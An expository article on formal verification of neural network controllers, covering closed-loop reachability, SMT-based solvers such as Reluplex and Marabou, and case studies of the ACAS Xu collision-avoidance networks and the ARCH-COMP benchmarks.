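# Formal verification of neural network controllers, and why it differs from designing a safe one

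## Neural controllers in closed loop and what has to be stated before a proof

Formal verification of neural network controllers means proving, or refuting, that a physical system controlled by a trained neural network stays within stated limits. The physical system, which control engineers call the plant, might be a car, an aircraft or a pendulum on a motor. A proof uses a mathematical model of how the plant's state changes. The network, called the neural controller, receives the plant's state (position and speed, say) at regular intervals and outputs an action, such as a braking command. The action changes the state, and the new state becomes the network's next input. Together, the plant and controller form a closed loop. Names for such systems include "neural feedback systems", "neural feedback loops" and "neural network control systems" (*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback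 Systems*, 2026).

People want proofs about neural network controllers because nobody writes down the rules these controllers follow. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until it does well on examples or in simulation, and an engineer who reads the weights afterwards learns very little about what the car will do. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of formal methods. Verification takes an existing program and seeks to prove that it meets a specification. Synthesis starts from the specification and generates a program that meets it by construction. Verification therefore checks a controller that has already been trained, and whether the result helps anyone make a better one is a separate question.

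### A loop small enough to check by hand

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. A ReLU unit (rectified linear unit) applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A sigmoid unit applies 1/(1 + e^−z), a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear, so its graph consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks. The graph of a sigmoid network curves everywhere, and the two kinds of network need different proof techniques.

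Take a plant whose state is a single number x, with the rule

x' = x + u,

where x' is the state one step later (not a derivative) and u is the controller's action. Let the network have two ReLU units and the output

u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x).

The system may start anywhere in the initial set [−1, 1]. From x = 0.8, the two units give 0.8 and 0, so u = −0.4 and the next state is 0.4. From x = −0.8, they give 0 and 0.8, so u = 0.4 and the next state is −0.4. In both cases u = −0.5x, so the loop halves the state at every step. The example is deliberately simple enough to work out without a solver, so that we know in advance what a tool should find.

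Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write the general case in the same form in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. If f(x, u) gives the plant's next state and π(x) is the network's output, the closed loop is the single function g(x) = f(x, π(x)), and running the system for ten steps means applying g ten times. In the small example, g(x) = 0.5x.

The reachable set at a given time is the set of all states the loop can be in at that time if it starts in the initial set. In the example, it is [−0.5, 0.5] after one step, [−0.25, 0.25] after two, and [−0.5^t, 0.5^t] after t steps. Computing this set exactly is impractical for most networks and plants of practical interest, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. A careless way to get one in the example is to bound x and u separately and add the bounds. Since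 x lies in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0.5], this gives [−1.5, 1.5] after one step. That interval contains the true set but is three times as wide, because x = 1 and u = 0.5 never occur together.

Even a loose over-approximation can support a proof. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) explains that the system cannot reach any state outside the computed set, so it is safe if all the unsafe states lie outside that set. The interval [−1.5, 1.5] proves that the first step is safe when the unsafe set is |x| > 2, but it is too loose to prove this when the unsafe set is |x| > 1.2, even though the true system never goes near 1.2.

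A method is sound if it never reports an unsafe system as safe, given its model of the system. It is complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles, given enough time. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "don't know" is sound and one that always answers "safe" is complete. The careless interval calculation is sound but incomplete, and tools try to recover completeness by splitting the problem into smaller pieces, which reduces the slack in the bounds.

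### Properties of the network and properties of the loop

Much of the work on neural network verification concerns the network by itself. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, define the open-loop problem as showing that no input in a set X produces an output in a set P of unsafe outputs. This may be enough for an image classifier. A typical open-loop task in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) is to show that the network still classifies an image correctly when its input is noisy.

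Verifying an open-loop property is not enough for a controller. In the small network, u is negative whenever x is positive, so the action pushes the state back towards zero. This property still holds if the same network is connected to a more responsive plant, x' = x + 5u, because the network has not changed. But the next state is then x − 2.5x = −1.5x, so each action overshoots zero and leaves the state farther away than before. A start at 1 leads to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375.

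The standard real-world example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turn advisories. Researchers compressed its original rules, stored in a very large lookup table, into 45 small ReLU networks, which became a favourite test problem for verification. A typical open-loop property is that the network commands a turn if another aircraft (the intruder) is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that such properties do not show that the aircraft stay apart, because that also depends on how the aircraft responds to a turn and what the networks command afterwards. They analysed the closed loop under assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Their search usually found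 a collision in less than a minute. In one case, the system turned the aircraft back when it was already moving clear of the intruder's path.

### Why more test runs do not add up to a proof

The initial set of the small example contains infinitely many starting states, and a test tries finitely many. One might hope that nearby starts behave alike, so that a fine enough grid of tests covers the gaps. Neural networks do not have to oblige. Add three more ReLU units to the small network, with the combined output

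2000 · [ReLU(x − 0.500) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.501) + ReLU(x − 0.502)].

This is zero everywhere except between 0.500 and 0.502, where it forms a spike of height 2. From x = 0.501 the loop now jumps to about 2.25. A tester who tries all 201 starting points from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01 finds no failures, because the spike lies between 0.50 and 0.51. A test with 100 random starting points misses the spike about nine times in ten.

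That spike is artificial, but Bak and Tran measured the same effect on ACAS Xu. They ran 1.5 million simulations from random starts, the number earlier researchers had used to assess the system, and repeated the batch a hundred times. When the two aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average. When their vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained no collisions. The simulations also missed collisions at higher speeds. With changing vertical separation, none of the 150 million runs produced a collision with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the closed-loop analysis found one at 964.1 feet per second.

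Sampling can fail even on a narrower task. Julian and Kochenderfer studied a toy problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. They wanted to know which actions a network could choose in each of 341,523 small cells of the state space. Random sampling, with 100 points per cell, found 344,126 combinations of cell and action. ReluVal, a complete verification tool, found 344,127 in less than half the time. The one missing combination matters because any argument about where the car can go next has to include every action the network might take.

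Although no number of good runs can prove that the system is safe, testing is still useful. A single run that ends in a collision proves that the system is unsafe, and tools search for such runs.

### What a problem statement has to contain

A claim that a controller "is safe" is too vague to prove. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines a closed-loop problem as a list of eleven items, some of which are just the dimensions of the state and the action. Apart from the network, the substantive items are the following.

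- The dynamics, that is, the equations of the plant.
- The initial set.
- The disturbances: everything that may push the state around without the controller's choosing it, and by how much.
- The control period, or how often the network acts.
- The property. An avoid property requires that the loop never enters the unsafe set. A reach property requires that every start leads into a goal set at some time, possibly a different time for different starts. Many problems combine the two.
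- The horizon, meaning the length of time or number of control steps that the proof covers.

The problem statement must include any processing of the network's inputs and outputs. In one benchmark, where a rotating weight steadies a cart, the force on the system is the network's output minus 10, so a proof that leaves out the subtraction applies to a different system.

For a full-sized example, consider the adaptive cruise control benchmark in the 2026 round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" in which the developers of verification tools run them on shared problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a car (the ego car) that follows another (the lead car), with a neural network in charge of the ego car's acceleration. Each car has a position x, a velocity v and an acceleration a, which change according to

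dx/dt = v,
dv/dt = a,
da/dt = −2a + 2a_c − 0.0001 v².

Here a_c is the acceleration command and the last term represents air drag. The middle part makes the actual acceleration lag behind the command by about half a second. The network has five layers of 20 units and outputs a_c for the ego car. Its inputs are the set speed of 30, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the ego car's speed, the distance D_rel between the cars and their relative speed. At time zero the lead car starts to brake with a_c = −2.

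The safe distance grows with speed: D_safe = 10 + 1.4 v_ego. The property is that D_rel never falls below D_safe.

| | Small example | Adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | x' = x + u | three equations for each car |
| Initial set | x in [−1, 1] | lead car: position 90 to 110, speed 32 to 32.2; ego car: position 10 to 11, speed 30 to 30.2; both accelerations 0 |
| Disturbances | none | none; the lead car's command stays at −2 |
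| Control period | one step | 0.1 s |
| Property | avoid \|x\| > 1.2 | avoid D_rel < D_safe |
| Horizon | 10 steps | 5 s, or 50 control steps |

If the benchmark's numbers are in metres and seconds, the cars start between 79 and 100 metres apart. The safe distance at the start is at most 52.28 metres, which leaves a margin of at least 26 metres. The property is stricter than the absence of a crash, because a gap of 50 metres at 30 metres per second violates it. All four tools in the competition verify the benchmark.

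### How each choice can change the verdict

The five-second horizon in the cruise control benchmark is so short that a plain cruise control can satisfy the specification while ignoring the car ahead. Suppose the ego car holds its speed at 30.2 metres per second. In the worst case, the gap starts at 79 metres. Over five seconds the braking lead car loses about 9 metres per second of speed, and the gap shrinks to about 67 metres, still well above the required 52.28. At seven seconds the gap is about 48 metres, and the same car violates the specification. The proof for the neural controller is valid, but meeting the specification for five seconds requires very little of a controller. In the ACAS Xu study, one of the collisions came at the end of a 159-second run. A proof with a two-minute horizon from that start would have been correct but would not have covered the collision.

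The boundaries of the initial set can matter just as much. When Bak and Tran failed to prove ACAS Xu safe over its whole operating range, they tried a smaller one. With the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved safety for a version of the system that rounds the state to a grid before the network receives it. This proof is useful only if the aircraft can be kept within that range, and Bak and Tran note that it does not carry over to the original system. With speeds between 950 and 1,000, the proof failed, and they found a collision in the original system at 964.1.

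The property also depends on the time between collision checks, which is one second in Bak and Tran's analysis. Two aircraft that approach head-on at a combined 2,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second, so they can pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods would extend the analysis to continuous time.

A disturbance can make one property fail while another still holds. If the state in the small example is pushed by up to 0.1 at each step, it still never leaves [−1, 1], so the avoid property holds. The reach property, that every start gets within 0.1 of zero, fails. Without disturbances, every start is there after four steps, but with a steady push of 0.1, a state that starts at 1 moves to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and so on towards 0.2, so it never gets within 0.1 of zero. Julian and Kochenderfer report a similarly conditional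 guarantee for the car on the hill, which reaches the top from every start as long as the disturbance stays within 0.25, where full throttle is 1.

The disturbance can also come from a person, as in VerticalCAS, another ARCH-COMP benchmark. This relative of ACAS Xu advises a pilot once a second to climb, to descend, or to avoid doing one of the two. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's aircraft, which is descending towards it, and the vertical separation has to stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. An advisory leaves the pilot some choice of acceleration. After "do not descend" or "climb", for example, the pilot may accelerate upwards at 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 feet per second squared. Some tools cannot analyse every possible sequence of choices, so the competition allows simplified versions in which the pilot always picks the middle value, or always the one that brings the aircraft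 closer together.

For a starting climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach, two of the competing tools, both verify the system with the middle value and falsify it with the worst. A rough calculation, which starts at 129 feet and assumes that the networks advise against descent from the first second, shows how small the difference is. With the middle acceleration, the separation is 111.2, 102.8 and 103.8 feet after one, two and three seconds, and then keeps growing. With the worst value, the weakest acceleration, it is 110.5, 100.1 and 97.7 feet, and the last of these is a violation. The same calculation reproduces the published verdicts for the benchmark's three other climb rates. The official specification requires safety for all choices the pilot may make, so the system fails it at −22.5, and verification with the middle value establishes only a weaker property. Even a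 proof with the worst value covers only a pilot who picks the locally worst acceleration every second. Another sequence of choices could lead to other advisories and, at least in principle, to a closer pass.

The control period is the easiest item to overlook. If the small network acts only at every fifth step and its output is held in between, the state goes from x to x + 5 · (−0.5x) = −1.5x, and the loop that used to settle at zero swings ever wider. Faster control is not always safer, however, and the single pendulum benchmark is a counterexample. An upright pendulum on a motor starts at an angle of 1.0 to 1.175 from the vertical, with an angular velocity of 0 to 0.2. The angle must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second. If this requirement applied from time zero, almost every start would violate it immediately. The network sets a new torque every 0.05 seconds, and the motor holds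 it in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verify this system.

The fourth tool, immrax, does not support holding the torque constant between control steps. It treats the network as if it adjusted the torque at every instant, and under that assumption the pendulum fails. Sasaki and colleagues show a simulated run from the upper corner of the initial set that is still outside the permitted range after 0.5 seconds. Both verdicts are correct because they concern different closed loops with the same plant and network, and an engineer has to know which loop the hardware resembles. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that a higher control frequency usually improves a controller's performance but can make its safety harder to prove, because each second of the horizon then contains more steps, and the slack in an over-approximation accumulates with every step.

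### Verified, falsified, unknown

A tool that receives a complete problem statement returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means it has proved the property for every start in the initial set and every permitted disturbance, over the whole horizon. "Falsified" means it has found a counterexample, which is a starting state, with disturbances if there are any, whose trajectory violates the property. "Unknown" means it has done neither.

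The third verdict exists because an over-approximation can confirm safety but cannot refute it. In the small example, the loose interval [−1.5, 1.5] overlaps the unsafe set |x| > 1.2, but the overlap contains only states that never occur. A tool that reported "falsified" because of such an overlap would raise false alarms. To refute a property, the tool needs an actual trajectory that violates it, and simulation is the easiest way to generate trajectories.

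This is why CORA begins most benchmarks with random simulated runs. A few runs often expose a bad controller within seconds, which avoids a long attempt to prove something false. A good guess at the starting point helps. In the double pendulum benchmark, one of the two controllers fails when every coordinate starts at the top of its range, and JuliaReach finds the violation there within eighteen control periods. But a simulation is a numerical approximation, so a run that barely violates the specification might not violate it in exact arithmetic. CORA therefore computes a reachable set around the violating trajectory before it reports "falsified", and JuliaReach also encloses its test run in computed sets.

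A result of "unknown" means that the tool could not settle whether the controller is safe, not that the controller is slightly unsafe. On a benchmark where a network must bring a quadrotor drone to a fixed altitude and hold it there, JuliaReach returned "unknown" although its simulations looked fine. CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the same controller for the same set of starting states. JuliaReach found a proof after its developers shrank the initial ranges for position and velocity from ±0.4 to ±0.004. That proof is sound, but it covers only one trillionth of the original set of starting states.

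## Checking a controller with SMT solvers

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. To check a controller, an engineer writes a formula that describes a failure by combining the initial set, the equations of the network and the plant, and the negation of the property. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they describe a counterexample, a run that starts in the initial set and breaks the property. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such run exists, and the property holds for every start in the initial set. Because the formula describes the loop exactly, neither result is affected by the loose bounds that make interval calculations end in "unknown".

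### The small example as a formula

Take the loop x' = x + u with u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x), and let the property be that the state is at most 0.6 after one step. With p and q for the outputs of the two units, the formula is

−1 ≤ x0 ≤ 1 (the initial set),
p = max(0, x0), q = max(0, −x0), u = −0.5p + 0.5q (the network),
x1 = x0 + u (the plant),
x1 > 0.6 (the negated property).

Everything here is linear except the two maxima. A ReLU unit is either active, when its output equals its input, or inactive, when its output is 0. Once we fix which units are active, only linear constraints remain, and those are easy to solve. If x0 is zero or positive, p = x0 and q = 0, so x1 = 0.5x0. For x1 to exceed 0.6, x0 would have to exceed 1.2, which the initial set rules out. If x0 is negative, x1 = 0.5x0 is also negative, so it can't exceed 0.6. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, which proves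 that x1 stays at or below 0.6 for all of the infinitely many starting states.

If we tighten the property to "at most 0.4", any start above 0.8 satisfies the new formula in the case x0 ≥ 0. The solver might return x0 = 1, which gives x1 = 0.5, and anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the loop once.

The same method finds the narrow spike that 201 evenly spaced test runs missed, because the algebra does not depend on the spike's width. For x0 between 0.500 and 0.501, the network with the spike gives x1 = 0.5x0 + 2000(x0 − 0.5). The inequality x1 > 1.2 then becomes x0 > 0.500475, and the solver can return a starting value such as 0.5005.

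### Reluplex

A general-purpose SMT solver can represent a ReLU unit as an if-then-else expression with two cases. With n units there are up to 2^n combinations of cases, and an ordinary solver tends to reach this worst case in practice. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver that extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear constraints, and postpones the choice between cases.

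Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. The values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their permitted ranges. The method picks a variable that is out of range, moves it back, and adjusts the variables that depend on it, which may push one of those out of range. It stops when every variable is in range, or when one is out of range and no variable it depends on can move to bring it back, which means there is no solution.

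Reluplex represents each ReLU unit as a pair of variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input. In the small example, suppose the query is x1 ≥ 0.4 and every variable starts at 0. Only x1 is out of range, so simplex raises x0 to 0.4, which brings x1 to 0.4. All the linear constraints now hold, but the first unit has input x0 = 0.4 and output p = 0. Reluplex sets p to 0.4. Since x1 = x0 − 0.5p + 0.5q, keeping x1 at 0.4 requires x0 = 0.6, so the unit's input and output no longer match. Further repairs move x0 to 0.7, 0.75, 0.775 and so on, approaching 0.8 without reaching it.

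To escape such loops, Reluplex counts the repairs to each pair and splits the problem in two at the fifth. One branch assumes the unit is active, and the other assumes it is inactive. In the active branch, "output equals input" is an ordinary linear equation, and simplex finds x0 = 0.8 directly. Many pairs never reach five repairs. Katz and colleagues work through a similar two-unit network in which repairs alone lead to a solution.

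Bound tightening can make even these splits unnecessary. For the query x1 > 0.6, the plant equation can be rearranged as x0 = x1 + 0.5p − 0.5q. Since p is at least 0 and q is at most 1, x0 must exceed 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. A positive x0 makes the first unit active and the second inactive, so x1 = 0.5x0 ≤ 0.5, which contradicts x1 > 0.6. The solver has proved the property without splitting on either unit. On real networks, Katz and colleagues often saw that after splits on about 10% of the units, the tightened bounds determined the phases of all the others.

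When the solver reaches a contradiction deep in the search, it identifies which guess caused the conflict. For example, if a conflict after eight nested guesses follows from the fifth alone, the solver can discard guesses six, seven and eight without exploring their alternatives.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries about two of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLU units. All eight queries had solutions, and each solver had four hours per query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within about a second and ran out of time on the rest, apparently whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

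Part of this speed comes from floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. SMT solvers normally use exact fractions, but a large network can require millions of simplex steps, and exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. Reluplex measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this raises confidence in the result but doesn't guarantee soundness. The algorithm itself is sound and complete, but because the program rounds, its "unsatisfiable" result is slightly weaker evidence than a mathematical proof.

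### Marabou and branch-and-bound verifiers

Reluplex used a modified open-source package for its simplex steps. Its successor, Marabou, began as a rewrite from scratch with its own linear programming engine (*Marabou 2.0*, 2024). At first, it had only limited support for reasoning about the network as a whole. Later versions compute bounds for whole layers before the search begins and can divide the search among many processors.

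Other current verifiers, such as alpha-beta-CROWN, rely even more on bounds. They use a method called branch and bound, which computes a bound on the network's output for all inputs at once instead of adjusting a trial solution, and splits the problem only where that bound is too loose. The bounds come from straight lines above and below each ReLU. For example, if the input z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies on or below the line 0.5z + 0.5 and on or above the line az for any slope a between 0 and 1.

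In the small example, we need an upper limit on x1 = x0 − 0.5p + 0.5q, so we use the line above q and a line of slope a below p. These give q ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x0 and p ≥ ax0. With a = 0, x1 ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x0, which can be as large as 1 and so doesn't rule out x1 reaching 0.6. With a = 1, x1 ≤ 0.25 + 0.25x0, which is at most 0.5, so x1 cannot reach 0.6 and no split is needed. The "alpha" in alpha-beta-CROWN stands for the search for good slopes.

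If no slope is good enough, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as x0 ≥ 0 and x0 ≤ 0, and draws new lines that fit more closely in each branch. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can handle many branches in parallel. Simplex is much harder to parallelize because it takes a long series of small steps that depend on earlier ones. However, verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst case.

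### Several steps in one formula

A formula for one step covers one action of the controller. To cover k steps, an engineer copies the network and plant equations k times and feeds the state from each copy into the next, which is called unrolling. A safety property over ten steps requires the state to be safe at every step, so its negation is that the state is unsafe at one or more steps. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) note in *OVERT* that it is enough to show that the negated property is unsatisfiable at each step in turn.

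The small network has two ReLU units, so ten steps contain 20 units and up to 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations of phases. Only two of these matter, because the state never changes sign. A positive start keeps the first unit active and the second inactive at all ten steps, and a negative start does the reverse. (From exactly zero, both units have input 0, so their phases make no difference.) A solver that tries every combination solves over a million linear problems, while one that tightens bounds after its first guess may solve only two.

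The naive approach does not scale to larger loops. The adaptive cruise control benchmark has a network with 100 ReLU units and runs for 50 control steps, so the formula contains 5,000 units, and the number of combinations has more than 1,500 digits. A formula for the 159-second ACAS Xu encounter that Bak and Tran found, with a new advisory every second, would contain 47,700 ReLU units. It would also have to encode which network is used at each step, because the system switches between networks according to its previous advisory.

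Unrolling gives more precise bounds. The careless interval calculation widens the interval by half at every step, so after ten steps it allows any state between −57.7 and 57.7. The true range is about ±0.001. The solver can derive this range from an unrolled formula because the action at step ten still depends on the state at step ten, which in turn depends on x0. Sidrane and colleagues give this as a reason to keep several steps together in one formula instead of bounding the state separately after each step.

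### Plants that are not linear

So far the plant has been linear, apart from the network's kinks. Reluplex and similar tools accept sums, multiplication by constants, and functions made of straight pieces. The cruise control benchmark already breaks this rule, because air drag depends on the square of the speed. A pendulum requires the sine of its angle, and a turning aircraft requires sines and cosines of its heading. Splitting into cases does not help, since a sine curve has no straight pieces to split into. (These plants also move continuously, so an engineer who wants a formula of this kind first has to turn the differential equations into a rule for one time step.)

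**Cutting the space into linear regions.** Sometimes the nonlinear part consists of many linear parts. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, consider a robot that moves among obstacles with straight edges. The robot obeys linear equations, but its network receives distances measured by a LiDAR, a scanner that sends out laser beams in fixed directions. A small move can make a beam miss one obstacle and hit another farther away, so the distances are a linear function of the robot's position only within a region where each beam always hits the same edge. Sun and colleagues therefore cut the floor plan into such regions. For 298 beams and obstacles with 12 corners in total, their algorithm produced 142,487 regions in 87 seconds.

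For each pair of regions, a solver then determines whether the robot can get from one to the other in a single step. It combines a SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, with a convex programming solver, which handles convex constraints (these include linear ones and can be solved efficiently). The SAT solver chooses a phase for every ReLU unit without using the numerical constraints. The convex solver then checks whether any position of the robot fits those phases. If none does, it finds a small set of constraints that contradict one another, and the SAT solver never again chooses phases that contain the same conflict.

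In the small example, a proposal that makes both units inactive requires x0 < 0 and −x0 < 0, which is impossible. Once the solver has ruled this out at each of the ten steps, 3^10 = 59,049 of the original million combinations remain. The reduction is far greater on real networks. For a network with 32 units in one hidden layer, Sun and colleagues found that only 11 of about 4.3 billion combinations were possible within a given region, and finding them took 2.8 seconds.

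This preparatory search took much longer for deeper networks. It took 43 seconds with 102 units in one hidden layer, 293 seconds with 102 units in two layers, and three and a half hours with only 62 units in three layers. The solver can reuse the conflicts it learned in the search whenever it checks a step out of the same region. Most of these one-step checks took less than 20 seconds with the learned conflicts and more than an hour without them.

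The result is a map of which regions can lead to which. Sun and colleagues mark the regions that contain obstacles as unsafe, then mark every region that can lead to an unsafe one, and repeat this until there are no more regions to mark. A robot that starts in any of the remaining regions stays safe for any number of steps, although the formulas describe only one step.

The small loop shows why this works. We can divide [−1, 1] into a left part below −0.5, a middle part, and a right part above 0.5. One step from the left or right part always ends in the middle, and one step from the middle stays there, so the state can never leave [−1, 1]. The method may reject safe starts, because it counts a region as unsafe if a single point in it can move to an unsafe region. The proof assumes that the robot never rotates its scanner and that the scanner measures without error.

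**Solving within a tolerance.** Most nonlinear plants are not piecewise linear. For general formulas that contain sines, no algorithm can always decide whether an exact solution exists. The solver dReal avoids this problem by having the user bound every variable and choose a small tolerance, delta. It then returns either "unsatisfiable", which means that no exact solution exists, or "delta-satisfiable", which means that a solution exists if every constraint may be off by up to delta. A solver that always ends with one of these answers is called delta-complete.

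For example, replacing the small plant with x' = sin(x) + u and keeping the same network gives x1 = sin(x0) − 0.5x0. To check whether x1 can exceed 0.6, the solver first bounds the two terms separately over the whole interval [−1, 1]. This gives a maximum of 0.84 + 0.5 = 1.34, which is too high to rule anything out, so the solver splits the interval. On [−1, 0], the sine is at most 0 and the control term at most 0.5, so x1 stays below 0.6. On [0, 1], the bound is 0.84, which is still too high, so the solver splits again. The bound is 0.48 on [0, 0.5] and 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 on [0.5, 1]. Since x1 stays below 0.6 on every part, the formula is unsatisfiable.

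The tolerance matters when the true maximum is close to the limit. The true maximum of x1 is about 0.3415, at x0 = 1. Suppose the query is x1 ≥ 0.342 and delta is 0.001. No start satisfies the query, but x0 = 1 satisfies the relaxed version, x1 ≥ 0.341, so the solver may report "delta-satisfiable" for a safe system. Someone then has to simulate the proposed start to check whether the failure is real. With delta at 0.00001, the solver must return "unsatisfiable". That answer is a proof at any delta, because the relaxation can introduce false failures but can't hide real ones.

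This approach can require many splits, because each additional variable gives the solver another direction to split. In practice, dReal therefore suits small networks and plants with few variables. Researchers often use it to check barrier certificates, which are functions that prove safety for unlimited time, because such a check concerns a single step or instant and needs no unrolling.

**Replacing curves with straight lines.** OVERT, the method of Sidrane and colleagues, approximates the plant's equations so that fast solvers for ReLU networks can handle them. It first breaks the equations into pieces with one operation each, such as v = sin(x). For a product of variables, it shifts both factors to make them positive, then rewrites x · y as exp(log x + log y), so that only functions of a single variable remain. It then replaces each curved function with a chain of straight segments above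 the curve and another below, and lets v take any value between them.

In the sine example, an upper bound for positive x is sin(x) ≤ x. The bounded system then satisfies x1 ≤ 0.5x0, which proves that x1 never exceeds 0.6. This bound is too loose to prove a limit of 0.4, because the solver can set x0 = 1 and the sine to 1, and report x1 = 0.5. The real plant moves to about 0.34 from there, so this counterexample is spurious. Adding a second segment, the tangent to the sine curve at x = 1, lowers the bound to 0.342, which proves the 0.4 limit.

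The segments have the same form as the pieces of a ReLU, so the plant and the network now fit into one formula. Sidrane and colleagues unroll it and pass it to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables, such as those recording whether a ReLU unit is active, can only be 0 or 1. The bounded plant can do everything the original discrete-time model can, so an "unsatisfiable" result is again a proof for that model, but a counterexample must be checked against it.

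As a shortcut, some researchers train a second neural network to imitate the plant. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) lists two studies that join such a network to the controller and verify the pair as one large network, which makes the formula piecewise linear from the start. But Sidrane and colleagues object that an imitation may err in either direction, so finding no counterexamples for it proves nothing about the plant.

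### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex mainly on the 45 networks that compress the ACAS Xu rules. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total, and five outputs, one score for each possible advisory. The lowest score determines the advisory, which is either "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary, or a weak or strong turn to either side. They wrote ten properties of the networks' inputs and outputs and searched for violations of each.

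| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours, timeouts excluded |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
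| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |
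| 9. Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

Each network has 300 units, but the search nested at most 69 guesses for any property, averaged over the networks tested on that property. This was a large advance at the time, since earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

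People still had to judge whether a counterexample showed a fault in the network or in the property. The failure of property 8 confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original lookup table that the developers had seen signs of in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. When property 2 failed on 35 networks, Katz and colleagues concluded that the property was at fault. The networks are strongly biased towards the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The developers considered this acceptable.

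The proved properties are also narrower than they sound. Property 3 covers only intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet ahead, with the system's own aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At those speeds, two aircraft at the same altitude take less than 0.7 seconds to come within 500 feet, which counts as a near mid-air collision. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the aircraft sideways by about a dozen feet. The network's output is sensible throughout the region, but at equal altitude no output could prevent the near collision.

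Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks". Both had worked on Reluplex, and the Reluplex paper leaves the question of whether the networks' advice avoids collisions to future work.

### What closed-loop analysis found

Julian and Kochenderfer used network verifiers as part of a larger proof. Tools such as Reluplex and ReluVal bound what the network can advise in each small part of the state space. A separate calculation then follows every way the encounter could develop within set limits on how the aircraft move. If none of these ends in a near mid-air collision, the system is safe.

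They applied this to two simplified systems of their own, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS (which advises turns), because parts of the real system were not public. The VerticalCAS networks compress a 1.22-gigabyte table to 103 kilobytes, but they agree with the table only 94.9% of the time, so earlier assurances about the table do not carry over to them. Julian and Kochenderfer report safety proofs for both systems, but they found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed the limits on the aircraft's motion far enough.

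These proofs covered an easier problem than ACAS Xu. HorizontalCAS has 125 ReLU units per network instead of 300, and the two aircraft fly at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. Even so, Bak and Tran report that the analysis took 227 hours of processor time, most of it to determine the networks' possible outputs in 74 million pieces of the state space.

Bak and Tran analysed the original ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds without reasoning about ReLU units. Their version of the system rounds the state to a grid, so the network can receive only finitely many inputs, and running it on each one gives its output. This also removes a nonlinear obstacle, because the network's inputs are distances and angles, which a linear solver cannot compute from positions but a program that runs the network can.

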